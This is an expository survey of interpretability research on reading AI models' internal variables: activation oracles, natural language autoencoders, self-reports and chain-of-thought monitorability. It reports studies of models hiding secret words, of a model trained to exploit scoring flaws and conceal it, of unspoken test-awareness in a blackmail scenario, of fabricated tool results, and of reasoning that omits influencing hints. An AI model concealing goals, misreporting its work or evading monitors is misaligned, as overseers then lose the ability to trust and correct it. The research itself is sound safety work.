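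Natural latents may also not exist for the parts of the world we care about. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that we can calculate from either, and are otherwise independent. The key and the light in the door example match only 90% of the time, so they share no informative quantity that we can calculate with certainty from either, and they have no exact natural latent. The approximate version doesn't help much. Knowing the light leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the key, so the formula guarantees only that Bob's variable determines the key to within 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty without any information.

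Grouping observations can improve the theorem's error bound. The bound grows with the number of observations, so it is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as 1,000 separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell expect a much better bound if we treat the rolls as two groups of 500, which should give approximately the same estimate of the bias. An agent that has to decide after one roll can't group rolls this way.

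The conditions also don't identify which variables matter for a choice. The temperature of the kitchen may be a natural latent, but it has nothing to do with why a robot picked up the soup. Whether a door is locked may decide what an agent does, but it might not be a natural latent if the only evidence is the position of one bolt. Wentworth and Lorell don't address choice. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those, and they concede that working out which words refer to which latents remains "hard work".

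Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. In the second half of the proof, Bob's latent variable is the raw observation X₁. A network that stored a photograph of the kitchen would meet the same condition, because anything we can calculate from the photograph is a function of it. McGrath and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing their probes with probes trained on the raw chessboard. The theorem doesn't show that Bob has a separate concept of temperature, or that the function connecting Bob's variable to Alice's is simple enough for anyone to find.

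### Shared concepts and alien ones

Wentworth and Lorell think different minds mostly converge on the same concepts. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be almost impossible if babies didn't already divide the world much as adults do. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain many concepts people recognise, and that different networks develop similar internal representations.

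They suggest two reasons why natural latents should be common to many minds. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited capacity would tend to use it for prediction. It is also the largest variable that we can read from either part alone, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs would tend to track it. These are informal arguments about what training favours, and the theorem doesn't prove them.

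The evidence from neural networks that different minds learn the same variables is weaker than it looks. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural for other minds. Two networks with similar internal representations could still divide the information into different variables, since a rotation preserves every distance between inputs. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. Its activations contain many human concepts, which supports convergence, but it also learned ideas that were new to grandmasters.

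Those ideas don't show that AlphaZero had alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, meaning concepts no human could ever grasp. A concept may be unfamiliar only because nobody has needed it, or because investigators have described it badly. The Othello network's representation of the board could have seemed alien until someone probed for "my stones" and "your stones". But failing to find an alien concept is weak evidence that none exist, because investigators mostly look for concepts they already have.

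Both views may be right about different variables. The position of a block affects many observations at once, so almost any agent that predicts those observations has a reason to track it. A chess network's estimate that a sacrifice will work may depend on hundreds of small details of one position, and the theorem doesn't suggest that another mind would combine them in the same way. Even if a formula connected that estimate to familiar concepts, it might be too long for a player to use.

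## Turning activations into written explanations

A probe or a sparse autoencoder produces numbers that a person has to interpret. Researchers have tried to automate this by training a language model to take another network's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences. But training usually requires correct answers, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each action it could take. Another network, called the reporter, receives the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

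Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the activations represent, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's activations may represent the theft, but the human simulator will answer that the diamond is there.

### Activation oracles

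One response is to train a model on many kinds of questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions whose answers aren't known. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this by further training copies of the model they wanted to study (the target model) to take activations as part of their prompts.

The prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder to

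h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the target model. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers have about the same strength.

The oracle was trained on roughly one million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone the target model had been told to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) just before or after the activations. Any collection of text can supply unlimited examples of this third kind.

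All these answers came from text the researchers could see, so they also tested the oracles on information the text did not contain. One test used 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle recovered the word from a single question 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open models, it answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. The open models got more than 80% right when asked directly.

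An oracle's answers can therefore contain information that is not in the text it is given, even about models whose activations were not in its training data. But on these tests its answers were usually wrong, and they rarely indicate uncertainty because nobody trained the oracle to do so.

### Where the answers come from

A correct answer may also have nothing to do with what the target model represents. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when it received only the original text and no activations.

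Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text again averaged 64%, so a method could pass these tests by recovering the text and ignoring everything else in the activations. When they gave the target model and the model describing it different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew. This is a mild version of the human simulator, since the answers are what a well-informed reader of the text would give.

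*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a similar problem with the released oracles on several safety-related tasks. A workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the answers were often too vague to be wrong and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed for detail. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text, which most of the training examples reward. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from using text that the target model wrote and from avoiding questions that nearby text can answer.

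Oracles should also be compared with methods that need no training. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text. For a new activation, the model looks up similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, removes the corresponding direction from the activation, and searches again. Its explanations covered 1.6 times as much of a passage's main content as an activation oracle's did. The test used activations averaged over whole passages, which may have put the oracle at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that oracles add little to what their training examples already contain.

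Oracles can learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of one model to conceal secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. These oracles became worse at finding their own copy's secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

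A linear probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was still there. Switching off the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 also made the correct word more likely again. Perhaps the oracles learned to ignore the word because it was always in the background and never part of a correct answer. Whatever the reason, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could make the oracle unable to report what that model conceals.

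### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. They start with copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared error

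L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² for whole activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received activations as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that first training the verbalizer on another model's guesses introduces unknown biases.

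Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The verbalizer's reward for a description is −‖h − AR(z)‖², so the reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of each activation and train the verbalizer to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

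This reward doesn't require readable English. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / p₀(w) )

where p(w) is the verbalizer's current probability of writing w next. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that p₀(w) is the corresponding probability just after the warm start, so the penalty grows as the verbalizer moves away from the style of Claude's summaries.

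Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. It also made the descriptions more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classifying texts. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

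### Testing explanations by experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the first repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already planned to end the second line with "rabbit".

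To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the results. They then changed the model's own activation at the end of the line to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The paper's main text puts the success rate at roughly 50%, while its appendix puts it at under 80%, and some of the lines made little sense. The edit shows that the description can be used to change the model's choice. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made mouse-related words more likely without replacing one plan with another.

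Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The resulting change to the activations produced more odd answers than a random change did, even though the edit did not name any number. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original result through Anthropic's public interface.

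The descriptions also helped find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This independent confirmation is good evidence that the descriptions can suggest useful hypotheses.

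In another case, the model used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of how its features affected its answer supported this.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that verbalizers do more than recover the original text. They combined activations for separate words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and had a verbalizer describe the result. No text had produced the combined activation, yet the descriptions included the word that completes the analogy, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never included the subtracted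 word. For analogies in which descriptions of the third word's activation ("woman") never included the answer, descriptions of the combination still included it 77% to 82% of the time.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested, but they could also represent this without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run it declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

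To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on a popular set of programming problems, 16% on a test for destructive actions, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

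Nobody can observe whether the model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards that representation and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

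These checks support comparisons between evaluations better than any particular percentage. Each response has 50 descriptions, and one flagged description is enough to flag the response. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses in which the model suspected nothing. The measure can also underestimate awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the relevant sentences.

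Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that none of the checks confirms the verbalizer's label, a belief about being tested. The checks show that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, but it could represent how artificial the prompt looks or the format of a benchmark. Either representation would probably respond to the same changes.

Researchers can set up cases where they have better evidence of what a model should know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes clerical tasks that are impossible because a tool is broken. The researchers kept the runs in which the model Qwen invented a result without admitting it, then looked for phrases such as "mock license records" in the descriptions. They did not use this test to compare versions of the method because the scores varied so much between training runs with different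 random seeds.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented study, which had supposedly found that the systems that score AI answers in training share 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in these scoring systems.

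According to Anthropic, auditors who had no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. For example, sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the odd behaviours. When auditors could search the documents from the model's initial training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no further benefit.

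The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights also contained information about the invented study. Some of its descriptions named the study, but we can't tell whether that information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. Either way, the descriptions can help an auditor find out what the model has learned. They can't establish why the model recommended chocolate in a particular reply, because the verbalizer could name the study even if the study played no part in that reply.

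The explanations also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned flaws in the scoring systems, but those trained on activations two-thirds of the way through did not.

### False claims in fluent descriptions

The descriptions often contain confabulations, or plausible but false statements. For example, the description of the carrot couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each description's claims about the input text and check them. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training.

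Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby words. Removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

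The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes, compare factual claims with the original text, and look for independent evidence before they trust a conclusion. These rules are sensible, but they are based on claims about the input text. The researchers did not measure how often claims about the model's reasoning are false, and the rules may not work for those. For example, a verbalizer that consistently misinterprets some kind of activation could repeat its mistake at every nearby word.

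*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) reports that confabulation grew during training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and attributes this partly to the reward. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 half the time and 1 the other half, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The reconstructor's best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the two descriptions get the same reward even though they fit different activations. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation.

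### What good reconstruction proves

A high FVE shows that a description contains enough information for its reconstructor to recover most of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that FVE tests identification, not explanation. They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, the second could be missing or false without affecting the score. To test the second claim, an investigator would have to change the activation and see whether the model became blunter.

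A description can also omit or misstate an important variable with little effect on the score. Suppose a network stores the answer to "Is this a test?" as +a or −a along one direction, and this accounts for 1% of the variance in its activations. Leaving the answer out of the description lowers FVE by 0.01. Giving the wrong answer instead doubles the error along that direction and quadruples the squared error, so it lowers FVE by 0.04. Both drops are small compared with the 0.2 to 0.4 that current autoencoders already lose, even if the model's decision depends entirely on that variable.

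Šekrst and Geld suggest checking a doubtful claim by the method from the rhyme experiment, in which the investigator edits the claim and reconstructs the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported the claim. Otherwise, the investigator can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also point out that this confirmation is hardest to get for hidden aims and deception, which are the main reasons for wanting the tool.

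Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. Imagine that the verbalizer swaps the words "safe" and "dangerous" in everything it writes, and that the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap and AV is the verbalizer, the complete process is

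(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

so every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person reading the text would be badly misled. The warm start and the style penalty make a swap like this unlikely, but the reconstruction score does nothing to prevent it. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who deliberately started an autoencoder with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, although judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%.

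Denamganaï then measured how much readers can learn from descriptions of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. Another language model had to pick out the true account. Its score was its improvement over a baseline, in which it read unrelated evidence, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. If the baseline is 0.60, a result of 0.65 scores 12.5%.

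The judge covered 92% to 100% of the distance when given the conversation itself, but with only the verbalizer's description it covered 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Various readers covered 58% to 74% when matching Qwen's descriptions to the right conversation. The descriptions therefore identify the conversation fairly well but are a poor guide to what is true about it. But some of the missing details may never have been in the activation, since it comes from a single word at a single layer.

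Another of Denamganaï's experiments addresses this doubt. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and running them again without the hint showed whether it had caused their answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, so the activation contained the information. But the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about whether it had affected the answer. Replacing the descriptions with an activation oracle's answers did not solve the problem.

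## Asking the agent which variables it used

If an agent uses language, investigators can ask it why it made a choice, without using a probe or a second model to read its activations. People usually learn each other's reasons by asking, although people are often wrong about their own reasons.

### How people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour or opinions and then asked them about it. In one, people wrote essays against their own view. Those who thought they had freely chosen to do so typically moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, although the experimenters had a record of their old one. In another, people repeated a learning task that involved electric shocks. Those with a weak reason for repeating it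 learned faster and reacted less to the shocks than those with a good reason, but they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

People answer readily when asked why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson argue that these answers come from general beliefs about what causes what. If so, people will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that someone observed their own reasoning. If a guest says they left a party because of the loud music, they may be right, but a stranger who heard the music could have given the same reason.

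Almost thirty years later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) noted that the article was cited constantly but that no experimental research programme had continued its work. More recent studies disagree about how well people can report what drives their choices.

### Access or a good guess

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of your own mind that others can't get in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them.

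Researchers test a language model for privileged access by comparing its reports with those of a second model that has the same outside evidence. In one study, a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a different model that read the same text did equally well, so the first model's answer was not evidence of privileged access.

Other comparisons have had conflicting results, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence "mixed". In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

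A model may predict its own behavior better than an observer can and still not know its reasons. It could work out what it would do in the situation and report the result. The agent at the door could predict that it will go without being able to tell whether the key or the lock made the difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls such self-prediction "self-modeling" and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

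### Stating the weights behind a choice

A better test asks about a variable that nobody could guess, which the experimenters know because they put it there. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute i, the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picked the option with the higher total

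Σ ωᵢoᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, adjusted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and 20 for quiet, and two condos differ only in these. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet, which gives 72 + 4 = 76. The second scores 0.5 for light and 0.9 for quiet, which gives 40 + 18 = 58, so Macbeth takes the first. If a model that has learned to choose by these weights reports that it gives quiet the most weight, the report is wrong.

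The models were trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker and were never given the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

Next, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices. The models could not guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences.

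Finally, they trained the models on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom the models had learned no special weights. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices. In the first row, the reports come from the original models and the choices from the trained ones.

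| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model that learned the weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The difference between the first two rows is strong evidence that the models' reports contained information about their own learned preferences. The reports were still rough. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every reported weight would leave it unchanged. People do not necessarily do better. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in research on humans was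 about 0.80.

The results for new decision-makers are useful but harder to interpret, because the attribute weights were no longer random. A sensible guess about what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal could be fairly accurate. Training on reports may have improved the models' access to their own attribute weights, or it may have taught them to express such guesses as numbers. All the tests also involved the same type of decision, a choice between two options with five attributes.

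Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the objection that a model might retrieve a stored fact about itself instead of monitoring the process that produces its decision. The difference would matter if something unusual affected one choice. A model that retrieves "Macbeth cares about light" would give that reason even if it had picked a condo this time because it was first in the list.

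### Explaining itself and explaining another model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They kept a target model fixed and trained two explainers to answer the same questions about it. One explainer started as a copy of the target and the other as a different model. The correct answers came from experiments on the target.

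In one task, the target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainers had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B. Without this training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half.

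The copy was also better at predicting the effect of copying activations from one run into another, for example from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". Its predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen.

These are large gains, and the training clearly matters more than the choice of explainer. But the copy may have an easy way to do the hint task. It could work out how it would answer the question without the hint, and its answer would often match the target's because it started with the target's weights. Its predictions would then be accurate even without any information about how the hint had affected the target.

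In a third task, the explainers received a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and described the kind of text that activates it. A language model scored the descriptions for similarity to existing labels. The copy scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the target's activations into its own format, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained that conversion separately.

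A close relative can therefore describe the target's features as well as the target's own copy can. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from having similar activations. This is still useful in practice, because the copy needed little training. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. But this access is less privileged than a person's access to their own hunger, which a close relative doesn't share.

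### Reasons in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. To test whether this text is a record of the decision, researchers add a cue to a question, check whether the answer changes, and then look for a mention of the cue in the chain of thought.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answers of openly available reasoning models. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 88% of cases, but in the final answer in only 33%, and in 12% they mentioned it in neither. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence. The gap varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5% of its reasoning texts and 72.5% of its answers, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0%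 and 0.0%.

The 88% is probably too generous as a measure of honest explanation, because the study counted keywords. A model could write "The hint says B, but I should work this out myself", choose B because of the hint, and still count as having mentioned it. Earlier experiments found that models acknowledged using hints in only a minority of their reasoning texts. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter score:

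score = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

It counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Written reasoning can also leave out variables because the model never needed to write them down. The Sokoban network formed its plans over repeated passes through its layers and produced no text. Language models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it out, and the more they can do this way, the less has to appear in the text.

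OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what makes this ability grow. One factor is how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which researchers measure by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to a network's design also help.

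They also measured how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. A model with more control could more easily leave a variable out of its reasoning even when the variable affects its decision. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect measures of how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading it.

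Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects results in which lower perplexity is associated with better reasoning without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers monitoring of agents' actions as well as their written reasoning, and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A model that can reason silently may not do so in a given case, but this ability removes one reason to expect its written reasoning to be complete.

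Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring of three models whose earlier training had made their written reasoning less useful. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage.

That helps someone who wants a warning, but the reward does not require the text to give the real cause. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B. Reasoning that ends "the dates match, so B" removes all uncertainty about the answer, even if the model chose B because of a hint and never compared the dates.

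### When a report can be checked

Investigators can check an agent's report when they can set or change the variable it names. Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had chosen the weights and could measure the models' choices. In the hint experiments, researchers can remove the hint and ask the question again. They can test a variable inside the network by changing the activations, if they know where it is.

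Changing one variable at a time can lead investigators to reject a good explanation. Suppose an agent goes through a door if it has a key or the door is unlocked. When both are true, changing only one doesn't stop the agent, even though its rule uses both. Investigators therefore have to ask the agent for its rule and test it in all four combinations of key and lock.

Some researchers also insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. They can easily check the answer because they know what they inserted. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input. A model that gives the right answer may have detected only that something was unusual.

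Other reports can't be checked in these ways. If a model reports that it refused a request because it suspected a test, investigators may not know whether or where it represents that suspicion. A report would be most useful in such cases, because investigators have no other source for the answer.

Plunkett and colleagues hope that training on reports people can check will improve reports that people can't. Their transfer results partly support this, but the new choices were similar to the old ones and the researchers could still measure the weights. A model could also learn to give the reasons investigators would accept, like the human simulator in the vault example. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking self-reports with experiments or other interpretability methods whenever the stakes are high.

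*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a network uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. Investigators can do this without knowing whether the report is true. Shared computation would be evidence that the report draws on the decision process, although the agent could still describe that process in the wrong words. In the paper's experiments, agents made good decisions long before they could faithfully report how they made them, and that ability then appeared suddenly during training.

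## Teaching people concepts they have no word for

An agent that gives its reasons in English has to use words that people already know, but some of its variables may match no human concept. Even if every variable can be translated into English, a translation as long as a book would be little help. But people often learn a concept before they have a word for it, usually from examples, so investigators could try to teach an agent's concept without describing it.

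Chess is a good place to try this because AlphaZero plays better than any person and makes moves that surprise grandmasters, even though McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the ideas behind such moves and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A revised account appeared in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

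### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and compared it with a line the search had rejected. If the preferred line serves some purpose, such as making the pieces more active, a quantity that tracks this purpose should be higher along that line. They looked for the quantity as a direction v in the network's activations:

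minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

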